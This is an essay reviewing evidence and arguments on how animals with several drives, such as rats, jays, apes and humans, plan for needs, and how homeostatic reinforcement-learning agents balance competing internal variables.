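*Animal emotion*, a review of how animals evaluate rewards, describes an experiment in which Bernard Balleine (1992) trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all without giving them food, so that they could learn nothing new from pressing. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But a separate group that had previously eaten the food while hungry did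 press more when they were hungry again. These rats had never pressed the lever while hungry before the test, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food.

Balleine and Anthony Dickinson call this process incentive learning, in which an animal learns how good an outcome is in a given state by consuming it in that state. It also applies when the drive falls. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that rats that learned to press a lever while hungry do not immediately slow down when they are full. In a two-action version described in the same review, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty, the rats did not work harder for the solution unless they had already drunk it while thirsty.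 Tasting the solution increased only the action that had produced it, so a general lack of energy cannot explain the result.

Rats that had eaten a food only when full seem to have needed to eat it while hungry before hunger would make them work harder for it, even though they already knew where it was and how to get it. This was true at least of foods that were new to them. A person would normally reason that food is worth more to someone who needs it. *On the origin of the reward function* similarly concludes that animals have to learn in which states rewards are worth more, even when evolution has made those rewards attractive from birth.

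Later work found a brain region involved in this step. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* describes mice that learned to press for sugar solution after two hours without food. Eleven then drank the solution after sixteen hours without food, while five comparison mice drank it after two hours again. The mice that had drunk it when hungrier later pressed more than the comparison mice. When the researchers suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex during the tasting, the mice still drank like hungrier animals but did not press more afterwards. A change in hunger can therefore change how an animal responds to food in its mouth without changing the value it uses to decide what to do.

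Because of incentive learning, the rat has only part of a goal-neutral planner. It can use what it knows about what the lever does to serve a new drive without more practice, but a change of drive does not by itself give it a new goal.

### A lever that meant salt

Salt is an exception, at least when the rat only has to react to a signal. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted twelve rats with tubes that could deliver liquid into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, the rat got a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third by no squirt. The rats could neither cause nor prevent the squirts. They quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes stayed pressed against the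 opposite wall.

After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state that laboratory rats on ordinary food almost never experience. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. None had yet tasted the salt solution in the new state. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third lever.

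The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day, when they licked as rats do for pleasant flavours. After five days with free access to salt, they partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution since the test. The lever's appeal therefore rose and fell with the rats' need for salt, without new experience of the solution it predicted.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a cue is only as attractive as the experiences it has come before. By that measure, the salt lever should have stayed repellent until the rats had tasted the salt again and liked it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces an alternative to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue combines with the body's current state, much as food itself tastes better to someone who is hungry. *A Neural Computational Model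 of Incentive Salience* turns the idea into an equation. In the form that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt, the pull of a cue $s_t$ is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned for the cue, $\kappa$ reflects its current state, and the last term adds the value of whatever comes later, scaled down by $\gamma$. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. Suppose that value is −2 and nothing of interest follows. If sodium shortage raises $\kappa$ to 20, the cue's value becomes about +1, and the rat approaches a lever it had always avoided.

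The equation doesn't explain why only the salt lever changed. If $\kappa$ rose for every cue, the sugar lever and the third lever should have become more attractive too. Robinson and Berridge propose that the salt lever reminds the rat of the salty taste, and that the brain re-evaluates this taste according to the body's current need. The rat therefore needs a simple world model to predict the taste from the lever, and a drive that can evaluate the prediction. Steven Byrnes later used this result in an account of how the brain learns what to want.

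The drive for sodium probably comes with a built-in link to the taste of salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives its simulated rats a positive starting estimate of what a salty taste will do for the body, because the dopamine system of real salt-deprived rats responds to the first taste of salt. Inexperienced rats that lack sodium also accept lithium chloride, which contains no sodium, as readily as table salt. They seem to seek a flavour that evolution has tied to the need, rather than work out what would meet it. A rat with a need that no ancestor had faced would have no such link.

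The rats also did not need a plan to approach the lever, which had never produced any salt when they nibbled it. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had to perform an action to get salt. When those rats first became salt-deprived, they did not perform the action until they had tasted the salt again. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since some salt-deprived rats in other studies did press more on a lever they associated with salt, or went back to a place where they had tasted it. Robinson and Berridge point out that such a lever is also a cue, so it could attract a rat that was not thinking about what pressing would achieve. The same rat may therefore update its attraction to a signal at once but its plans only after tasting the salt again.

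### Planning for tomorrow's hunger

In all these experiments, the animal felt the relevant need at the moment of the test. People also prepare for needs they do not feel, for example by buying groceries right after a large meal. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, holds that other animals cannot do this. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that an animal can pursue tomorrow's food if it is hungry today, but cannot act to satisfy a future drive that conflicts with its present one. Storing food does not by itself refute the hypothesis, because an animal can have an urge to store food without any idea of the winter ahead. Scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide food and retrieve it later, will even hide stones when they have nothing suitable to eat.

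Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) tested the hypothesis by making western scrub-jays tired of one food at a time. They fed the birds either powdered peanuts or powdered dog kibble, which the birds could eat but not hide, and then let them hide pieces of both foods. Jays normally hide less of a food they have just eaten a lot of. Before the birds recovered their stores, the researchers fed one group the same powder again and the second group the other powder. A bird in the second group that ate peanuts before hiding food and kibble before recovery would want to hide kibble when hiding food, but peanuts would be more welcome at recovery.

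On the first round the birds could not have known this. On later rounds, the second group shifted towards hiding the food it would want at recovery rather than the food it currently wanted, while the first group continued to favour the food it wanted at the time. This directly challenges the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the second group acted on a future appetite that conflicted with its present one.

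*Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports Suddendorf and Corballis's objection that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. The objection limits the result, but the jays' shift toward storing that food still needs explaining, even if their present appetite kept it from becoming an outright preference.

A simpler explanation is that finding hidden food rewarded some kinds of hiding more than others. A bird that hid peanuts and later found them when it wanted peanuts might become more likely to hide peanuts again, without thinking about the future. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, reply that jays also hide less of a food that is regularly spoiled or missing when they return, even after delays too long for direct reward or punishment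 to work. But a jay that digs up a peanut may remember hiding it, and the pleasure of finding the peanut could then strengthen the remembered action without any need for foresight.

A study by Raby and colleagues (2007) avoided rewarding jays for hiding food in the right place. For several days, the jays woke up in one of two rooms, one where they always got breakfast and one where they never did. They had only powdered food, so they could not practise storing any. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole food. According to *Time in mind*, the eight birds were full but hid an average of 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other ($p$ = 0.02).

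This too has an associative explanation, because a room where a bird has repeatedly gone hungry might make it want to store food there. *Episodic memory in animals?* describes a further experiment in which the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but peanuts in one and kibble in the other. They tended to store each food in the room that would lack it. Hunger alone cannot explain that choice, although the birds could have followed a rule of storing each food where they had seen less of it.

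*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* tested this rule against planning from memories of particular past events, in two experiments where the explanations predicted different patterns. The Eurasian jays, a species related to scrub-jays, matched neither prediction and spread their food roughly evenly across the available places. There is also little sign that scrub-jays consider when they will be able to collect their food. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, the birds showed no preference between trays they could reach again after one hour, 25 hours or 49 hours. They might not mind waiting, or they might not represent the delay at all. The case that jays can act against their present appetite is reasonable, but it rests on small experiments and provides little evidence about whether they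 can do so outside food storage.

Apes have prepared further ahead, though to satisfy a desire they already had. Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape into the room, where it found two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. After a few minutes, the ape had to move to a waiting room, and a keeper removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, now unblocked. The apes took suitable tools with them and brought them back more often than chance would predict. One orangutan and one bonobo also did so after a fourteen-hour overnight wait.

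The apes might have liked carrying objects they associated with food. To test this, Mulcahy and Call rewarded other apes for bringing back the right tool when there was no apparatus to use it on. These apes did much worse, so the association alone probably does not explain the main result. However, all the apes in the main experiment could see the reward when they chose a tool, and presumably wanted it then. The study is good evidence that apes can prepare for a later action, but it does not test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the apes did not have to put a future drive ahead of a present one.

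### How present hunger affects human plans

People can say what they will need next week, but their present state still affects their choices. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery the following week. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the workers chose at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry or full. The snacks included fruit and less healthy options such as chocolate bars and crisps.

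| | Snack to arrive at a hungry time | Snack to arrive at a full time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at a hungry time | 78% chose an unhealthy snack | 42% |
| Chose at a full time | 56% | 26% |

On average, expecting to be hungry when the snack arrived raised the share of workers choosing an unhealthy one by 33 percentage points. Being hungry when they chose raised it by 19 points, even though that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived. The study used time of day as a proxy for hunger, so some of the difference could reflect other changes over a working day, such as tiredness. Still, the pattern suggests that people can plan for a drive they don't feel, but estimate it partly from the drive they feel now.

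### Similar drives, unequal planners

Rats, jays, apes and humans all have hunger, thirst and fear, and each animal must serve all three with one body. Yet a rat that knows how to get food may have to taste it while hungry before acting on that knowledge. This is evidence against the strong claim that settling conflicts between drives is enough to produce a fully goal-neutral planner, one that a new drive could direct at once. It is compatible with a weaker claim, that competing drives give some advantage to shared knowledge but other conditions decide how far an animal develops it. Tolman and Gleitman's rats, which used what they had learned while seeking food to avoid a shock, fit the weaker claim well.

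Salt appetite is a problem even for the weaker version. If one planner served every drive, a rat's first sodium shortage should change its actions as quickly as it changes its attraction to a lever. Studies usually find that it does not, which suggests that evolution has connected particular drives to particular kinds of behaviour separately. Much simpler animals may lack even the shared knowledge. Croake cites a study in which 65 earthworms explored a runway and a maze without reward, then showed no sign of having learned anything when a reward appeared. One negative result is weak evidence, and the reward may not have suited worms, but earthworms also have several needs to meet with one body, so those conditions may not be enough to produce shared knowledge.

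The problems posed by each species' environment explain the differences in planning between species at least as well as the number of drives does. For example, jays depend on stored food, and the best evidence that they can act against their present appetite comes from food storing. Brain size and, in humans, language could also account for much of the differences. Humans may have a few more drives than rats, depending on how one counts, but the two species differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot show what the extra drives contribute.

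## The philosophers' argument that many drives favour represented goals

Comparing species can't isolate what extra drives contribute, so some philosophers have asked instead what an animal with several needs would gain by representing its goals. Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, complained that evolutionary accounts of the mind had treated belief and desire together, even though an animal could have a detailed picture of its surroundings and still act on a simple ranking of drives. He asked "what use is a utility function?", meaning a scale that gives every outcome a value, and warned readers not to bet on his own answers. His 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World* gives those answers a full chapter, which is the closest existing argument that arbitration between drives favours a planner.

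### Why a fixed ranking is usually enough

Sterelny distinguishes drives from preferences. He uses "drive" roughly to mean a homeostatic drive, which often prompts action through a feeling such as thirst. A preference represents a state of the outside world that the animal is trying to bring about. The animal can therefore use it in means-end reasoning, working out which actions would lead to that state. His clearest examples are games such as chess and bridge.

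Sterelny's account of motivation depends on his account of belief, which *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains in detail. A cockroach runs when hair cells on its head detect a gust of air, such as a striking toad makes. Responding to a single cue in a single way takes few resources and works well while the cue is reliable. But other animals often make cues unreliable. Cuckoos lay eggs that resemble a reed warbler's own, so the warbler has to consider an egg's size, colour and time of appearance, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Sterelny thinks an animal has something like a belief once it combines many cues into one internal state and can use that state to choose among several responses.

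Sterelny denies that the same pressure acts on motivation. The parts of one body all depend on its survival, so none benefits from sending the others false signals, and natural selection should make signals of need clearer over time. An animal that feels thirsty when it is short of water has no obvious use for a preference about drinks as well. If two drives call for incompatible actions, a built-in ranking can decide between them, for example by always putting escape before water and water before food. Sterelny cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built machines in which one simple control layer overrides another and no layer calculates the value of the options. The sea slug's egg-laying hormone, which stops it from eating, works in a similar way.

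Sterelny rejects the step from arbitration to planning for most animals. He makes an exception for hominids and perhaps a few other species, though he doubts that preferences have completely taken over even in humans. He suggests preferences might have been worth having because they free an animal from depending on an immediate pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and make decisions more efficient when many behaviours are available. They also let the animal manage with fewer separate motivational states, settle conflicts without giving all control to the strongest drive, and cope with needs that none of its ancestors had. Metapsychology's review of the earlier book, *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, identifies the variety of responses open to an animal as the main pressure for preferences. On that reading, a creature with one drive and many options would need preferences more than one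 with many drives and few options.

Social status is his best example of a goal that a simple drive could not handle. According to *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post about the chapter, no pattern of sights or sounds is common to everything that raises a primate's status. Winning a fight, grooming the right ally or staying out of a quarrel might each raise it. To track its status, the animal needs an abstract representation of who outranks whom and who supports whom.

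This shows that an animal needs a rich representation to recognise status, but pursuing status may take less. The chemist at the conference might want a professor's good opinion, an invitation to speak and a prize. She may have learned to want each one separately, because similar things had brought her respect. If her brain registers respect as rewarding when she receives it, she could pursue status all her life without ever representing it as a goal.

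### Whether preferences are a separate kind of motivation

In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) doubts that any of the supposed advantages separates preferences from drives. Elaborate goals, like drives, seem to depend on feelings. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliott, who had lost his emotional reactions and could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without making it. Some basic drives also have targets in the outside world. The male sex drive, for example, aims at fertilisation, regardless of which hormones turn it on and off. Matthen argues that even hunger, the standard example of a drive, is a desire to eat.

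Papineau adds that animals can acquire new wants by simple association. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value the landmark and will learn other ways to reach it, at least until it finds that food no longer follows. Many birds and mammals learn this way, so new wants are not evidence of a special motivational system.

Sterelny thinks that when an animal's drives conflict, the strongest one determines the action and the others have no effect. He contrasts this with chimpanzees that suppress their cries while mating, to avoid detection, and sparrows that call others to join them at a risky feeding site. *Drives and Preferences* says the claim that only represented goals could produce such behaviour has an "air of stipulation". Papineau replies that an animal has no reason to give one drive complete control unless its drives call for incompatible movements.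 An animal that can eat and watch for predators at the same time will do both, but if it can't, one drive has to determine what it does, whatever kind of motivation it has.

Papineau is right about those two cases, but an animal may also be able to compromise. Suppose the best water is at the river and the best food is in an orchard, while a clearing has fairly good supplies of both. Thirst alone would send the animal to the river, and hunger alone to the orchard. It will choose the clearing only if something adds up what each place offers. Avoiding a winner-take-all contest between drives is therefore an advantage, though the animal may not need represented goals to get it.

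According to Papineau, humans can want more things than other animals because they can represent more things. This explanation emphasizes the world model over motivation, but his test for belief-like states makes the number of drives relevant to how a world model develops. He proposes that a state is belief-like if it can serve different motivations. For example, seeing a fruit tree leads an overheated animal to move into its shade and a hungry one to climb it. An animal with several drives has more use for such knowledge than an animal with one.

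But an animal can have several drives without sharing knowledge between them. Papineau describes frogs, which use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats. They keep this information in separate channels, so damage to a frog's visual system can remove one of these abilities and spare the others.

He suspects that most animals store what they know about causes in a similarly restricted form. A rat's knowledge that a lever brings food may be only a tendency to press the lever when hungry, in which case the rat can use it only to press the lever. A goal-neutral planner needs causal knowledge in a form it can use for any goal.

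### Computing a response instead of storing it

Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, also finds that Sterelny leaves the relative benefits of the two systems unclear, and proposes a different benefit. An animal that can consult an explicit goal does not have to memorise which action suits each state of the world. Schulz says only that this can be an advantage, because whether it is one depends on the details of the case.

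Schulz's *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, which summarises part of his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*, distinguishes two ways that representation can make decisions more efficient. Representing the world lets an animal group many perceptions together. An ape, for example, can treat an offer to join a coalition as the same whether it comes as a gesture or a glance. Representing goals lets the animal compute what to do without a table of reactions. *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, the book's chapter on goals, attributes this second gain to patterns in how the animal reacts. If all of an ape's good choices fit the rule "join whichever coalition would improve my rank most", it can store the rule and work out each choice when it comes up.

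Computing a response takes more time and attention than reacting by reflex. Schulz therefore expects it to be worthwhile when good responses depend on more than a few perceptions, the animal can compute them fairly easily, and the environment often changes. Ape politics fits these conditions well, because group membership changes and an ape can make decisions using a few variables, such as a coalition's size and the ape's own rank. Unlike Sterelny's argument, Schulz's does not depend on animals gaining new abilities. When the philosopher Shannon Spaulding asked whether some decisions are impossible without representations, Schulz agreed that some causal decisions are hard to make by reflex. For example, an animal that knows that A causes both B and C can immediately act on A to get B. But he thought that a reflexive animal could imitate this if it learned quickly enough.

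Counting stored entries shows when the saving is large. Suppose an animal has five drives and faces 200 possible situations, with four possible actions in each. If the strongest drive always decides, the animal needs a table with one response for each drive in each situation, or 5 × 200 = 1,000 entries. A planner needs five goal descriptions and a world model that records where every action leads, which takes 200 × 4 = 800 entries. If the machinery for searching the model takes the equivalent of another 300 entries, the planner's total is 1,105, slightly more than the table's.

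Now add a sixth drive. The table needs another 200 responses, for a total of 1,200. The planner needs one more goal description, for a total of 1,106, so it is now the cheaper design. With $D$ drives, $S$ situations, $A$ actions in each and search machinery that costs $C$, the planner is smaller when

$$SA + D + C < DS$$

An animal with two drives would need only 400 stored responses, while the planner would need 1,102 entries. The table is also smaller when situations fall into a few types. If the 200 situations came in ten types, and each drive called for the same response to every situation of a type, five drives would need only 50 responses. Regularities can shrink the world model too, for example if an action has the same effect nearly everywhere. A goal may also take far more than one entry to describe. A description of water is probably short, but a description of high status might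 take hundreds of entries.

Computation time matters as well as storage. With four actions available at each step, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six actions, and a planner without good heuristics might have to consider most of them. A table needs only one lookup, and that speed matters to a cockroach under attack from a toad. A reflexive animal also doesn't read through its whole table before acting, so a response it rarely uses may require little beyond the tissue that stores it. Schulz's argument needs a way to compare that requirement with the resources used in thinking, but the figure for the search machinery in the count is assumed, not measured. A large artificial network has so much storage that the saving may hardly matter there, unless training favours compact solutions for some other reason.

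### Ranking actions without representing goals

Spurrett (2013, in *Important Sources*) was puzzled that Sterelny's chapter said so little about trade-offs, since any animal with many possible actions has to divide limited time and energy among them. Two years later, Spurrett disputed the premise that signals inside the body are clear. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. Temperature is also hard to read because the ratio of cold to warm receptors varies across the face, from about eight to one on the nose to about four to one on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. None of this involves deception, but the brain still has to combine several ambiguous cues to find out what the body needs.

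Perfect signals would not solve the problem either, because an animal that knows exactly how cold it is must still choose how to respond. It can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and these options differ in how much energy and time they take and how dangerous they are.

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, adds that an animal with a strictly fixed ranking of needs will miss worthwhile gains. Suppose water always outranks food. If one site offers ten units of water and no food, and another offers nine units of each, the animal will always choose the first, giving up nine units of food for one of water. Real animals are often more flexible. For example, very hungry ones accept risks while foraging that well-fed ones avoid. Switching between broad modes, such as foraging and fleeing, helps only partly, because the animal still has to decide when to switch and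 what to do within each mode.

Spurrett's solution is to rank the available actions by their expected value in the current situation. He also calls these rankings preferences, but they are much simpler than Sterelny's. An agent can assign a high value to "go left" without representing what is on the left.

Spurrett's evidence that this can work is model-free reinforcement learning, which he describes in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* as a kind of existence proof. The learner keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After acting, it compares the reward with its estimate and adjusts the estimate towards the result. If it expected 2, received 3 and moves a tenth of the way, its new estimate is 2.1. In longer tasks, it also counts the value of the situation it has reached. In some problems this procedure comes close to the best possible behaviour,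 although the learner never records which situation follows which action. Sea slugs can do some reinforcement learning. Spurrett cautions that researchers often give such programs a ready-made description of the situation. A chess program, for example, does not have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

Such a learner can make compromises if it keeps separate values for each drive, multiplies them by the current needs and adds them up. The imaginary animal would need 5 × 200 × 4 = 4,000 values. The sums would be only approximate, because each value is calculated as if later actions will serve only its own drive. The animal could instead store a response for every combination of strong and weak drives. Five drives make 32 combinations, and a sixth doubles the number.

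| Way of choosing | Entries with five drives | Entries with six drives |
|---|---|---|
| Table in which the strongest drive decides | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Action values for each drive, added according to need | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Table for every combination of strong and weak drives | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| Shared world model, goal descriptions and search | 1,105 | 1,106 |

The planner can make the same compromises with almost no extra resources, by scoring each outcome on all the drives together. Competing drives therefore favour a planner much more when the animal has to balance them than when it can act on the strongest.

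### From several drives to a planner

An animal's drives share the same limbs, so the animal needs some way to schedule the use of those limbs. Spurrett lists several that would work: a hard-wired hierarchy of reflexes, broad modes of activity, a set of lookup tables, or a ranking by value. Ranking by value can operate very close to the muscles. He describes experiments in which, before a monkey moved its eyes, the activity of cells in its brain's maps of eye movements reflected how much juice it could expect from looking at each target. None of these methods requires the animal to work out a sequence of actions.

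An animal that plans can adjust to a change in the world more easily than one that only ranks options by stored values. Suppose a flood washes away a crossing that the imaginary animal uses to reach food, water and shelter. Once a planner finds the crossing gone, it can correct the affected entries in its world model and compute new routes for every drive. An animal with only stored values has to relearn many of them through unsuccessful trips, one drive at a time. It also has no values for a new goal until it has collected some rewards.

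The drives in the count could be goals of any origin, including the subgoals that Wentworth expects even a single drive to produce. A reader's comment under *Drives and Preferences* gives a possible real example. Campers in California hang their food from trees to keep it from bears, and according to the comment, the bears have learned to look for the ropes and climb after the bags. Hunger alone gave them the new subgoal of finding a rope. The bears may just have come to value ropes by association, as Papineau's animal values its landmark, but the pressure to adapt came from the campers, not from a second drive.

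The novelty of goals matters as much as their number. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to build good responses to hunger and thirst, and each animal practises them every day. A table of responses works best for goals like these and worst for a goal that comes up only once, since the animal has no chance to fill in the responses. Basic drives are few and old, whereas the subgoals that serve them can be numerous and new, so subgoals are probably the stronger reason to have a planner.

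Drives produce one kind of novelty, because their relative strengths change from hour to hour. Six drives with ten levels each would allow a million mixtures of need, far more than an animal could learn separately. But an animal can handle a mixture it has never felt before by reweighting its stored values and adding them together. It would need a planner only if the new mixture also called for a sequence of actions that its stored values could not supply.

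## Simulated agents that must keep several internal variables in balance

A programmer can give a simulated agent exactly four needs, which is impossible with a rat, and can change how the agent learns without changing its environment. Simulations therefore allow a more direct test of how competing drives affect an agent. Most of them build on a theory that combines any number of drives into one reward.

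### One reward from many drives

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from a body with $N$ regulated variables, such as temperature and blood glucose. If $h_i$ is the current level of one variable and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the drive is a kind of distance between the body's state $H$ and its ideal state:

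$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

As in the study of salt appetite, which took its formula from this theory, the reward for an outcome is the fall in $D$.

The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how the needs interact. If both are 2, $D$ is the straight-line distance. If both are 1, $D$ adds up the shortages, and a unit of food earns a reward of 1 whether the animal is slightly hungry or starving. Keramati and Gutkin make $n$ larger than $m$, and both larger than 1, so that a large shortage counts for more than several small ones.

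Suppose $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, and an animal is four units short of food and one unit short of water. Its drive is $\sqrt{4^4 + 1^4} = \sqrt{257}$, or about 16.03. A unit of food lowers this to $\sqrt{3^4 + 1^4} = \sqrt{82}$, or about 9.06, so the reward is 6.98. A unit of water lowers it only to 16, for a reward of 0.03. The same formula gives these rewards in other states:

| Short of food by | Short of water by | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water |
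|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.98 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.03 | 6.98 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.00 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.87 | 5.63 |

Swapping the two shortages also swaps the rewards. The reward function is the same in every row, but the animal has to look for food in the first row and water in the second to earn much reward. An agent trained on a single reward may therefore need to pursue different goals at different times if the reward depends on the state of its body.

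The table also shows that drives compete. A unit of food earns a reward of 7 when the animal has enough water but only 4.27 when it is equally short of both. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to findings that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The last row shows that after one unit of food, water is three times as rewarding as a second unit of food, so this formula also wrongly predicts that the mice would alternate between the two spouts.

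Keramati and Gutkin's formula is a form of scalarisation. It gives food and water a common currency by construction, so the success of simulated agents that use it is not evidence that brains have such a currency. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a simpler form for robots and other artificial agents, in which a designer subtracts a penalty for internal imbalance, weighted by $\lambda$, from the task reward. If $\lambda$ is too small, a cleaning robot may get the most reward by working until its battery is flat. Keramati and Gutkin's formula does not need a separate weight for each state of the body, because the relative value of food and water follows from the shortages themselves. Its exponents still have to be set, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set them.

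### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Animals usually prefer a reward now to the same reward later. Reinforcement learning represents this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward one step away by $\gamma$, a reward two steps away by $\gamma^2$, and so on. If $D_t$ is the drive after $t$ steps, the total discounted reward is

$$(D_0 - D_1) + \gamma(D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

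Every drive after the first appears twice. For example, $D_1$ is subtracted in the first bracket and added back in the second, multiplied by $\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots\right)$$

The agent can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for agents that end at their set points. It also holds for an agent that runs forever, as long as its drive stays bounded. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) extend the proof to continuous time in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*.

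Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent starts with a drive of 6. If its drive falls to 3 and then to 0, it earns 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. If its drive first rises to 20 and then falls to 0, it earns −14 + 0.9 × 20 = 4. An agent that did not discount would earn 6 either way, even if a drive of 20 came close to killing it, because the punishment for the rise would cancel the extra reward for the larger fall. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason for animals to discount the future. But the problem comes from defining reward as a change in drive. An agent penalised at every step for its current drive would avoid the detour without any discounting.

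The proof identifies the best behaviour but not how an agent finds it. A table of habits, a neural network and a planner could all maximise the same reward. Even preparing for a need in advance may not require a planner. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response by trial and error. After the cue it could either warm itself or do nothing, and its reward included all the changes in its drive over the next 24 hours, so warming itself earned more reward. An animal can therefore act on a need it doesn't yet feel if the same cue has preceded that need many times, but the scrub-jays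 that stored food at their first opportunity had no such practice.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable, and that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a challenge. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin are more optimistic in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They cite a proposal that people treat financial targets as set points, and evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus regulate social contact much as other circuits regulate hunger. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), some simulated agents sense a partner's internal state as well as their own.

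Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating shows why such set points are hard to test for. If an animal's drive is the square of its shortage, and a tasty food gives it a bonus reward $T$ beyond any relief from hunger, then the animal behaves exactly as if it received no bonus and had a set point higher by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the energy in each portion. With portions of one unit and a bonus of 4, the apparent set point rises by 2. An observer who sees only how the animal eats therefore cannot tell whether it likes the taste or is defending a higher level of energy.

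### One learner or four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether an agent with several needs does better with one learner or with a separate learner for each need. Their agent moved on a grid with four resources, each concentrated at a different corner of a square. It observed the resource levels in the nine cells around it and the levels of four internal variables. Each variable started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. Moving to a cell raised each variable by the amount of the matching resource there, so staying at one corner satisfied one need while the other three grew. The agent had one run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

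In one design, a single neural network learned to estimate the value of each possible move, which is the total discounted reward that would follow it. The reward combined all four needs using Keramati and Gutkin's formula, with exponents 4 and 2 as in the example above. In the other design, four smaller networks each learned from the reward for one need. The agent added the four networks' values for each move and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. Dulberg and colleagues used the discount factor that worked best for the single network in both designs, which should, if anything, have favoured the single network.

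Agents that learn by trial and error usually need to make many random moves at first, or they may settle on a poor habit before finding a better one. The single network did better the longer this random period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The four learners did as well as the best single networks, or better, with a random period of just one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one need also serves as exploration for the others. When the agent goes to one corner for food, the learner for water also learns what is there.

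The four learners also reached stable levels sooner, while the single network first overshot its set points. Halfway through each run, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, far above any level the agent had experienced. The four learners kept the other three variables near their set points. With the single network, those three drifted and did not clearly recover. Dulberg and colleagues expected this, because a learner rewarded for meeting only one need can ignore the others.

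Part of the difference may come from the rewards, however, because the two designs had slightly different objectives, and small needs counted for much more in the one with four learners. With one variable and exponents of 4 and 2, the drive is the square of the shortage. If an agent were four units short of food and one unit short of water, its food learner would therefore get a reward of 7 for a unit of food, and its water learner would get a reward of 1 for a unit of water. The single network would get 6.98 and 0.03.

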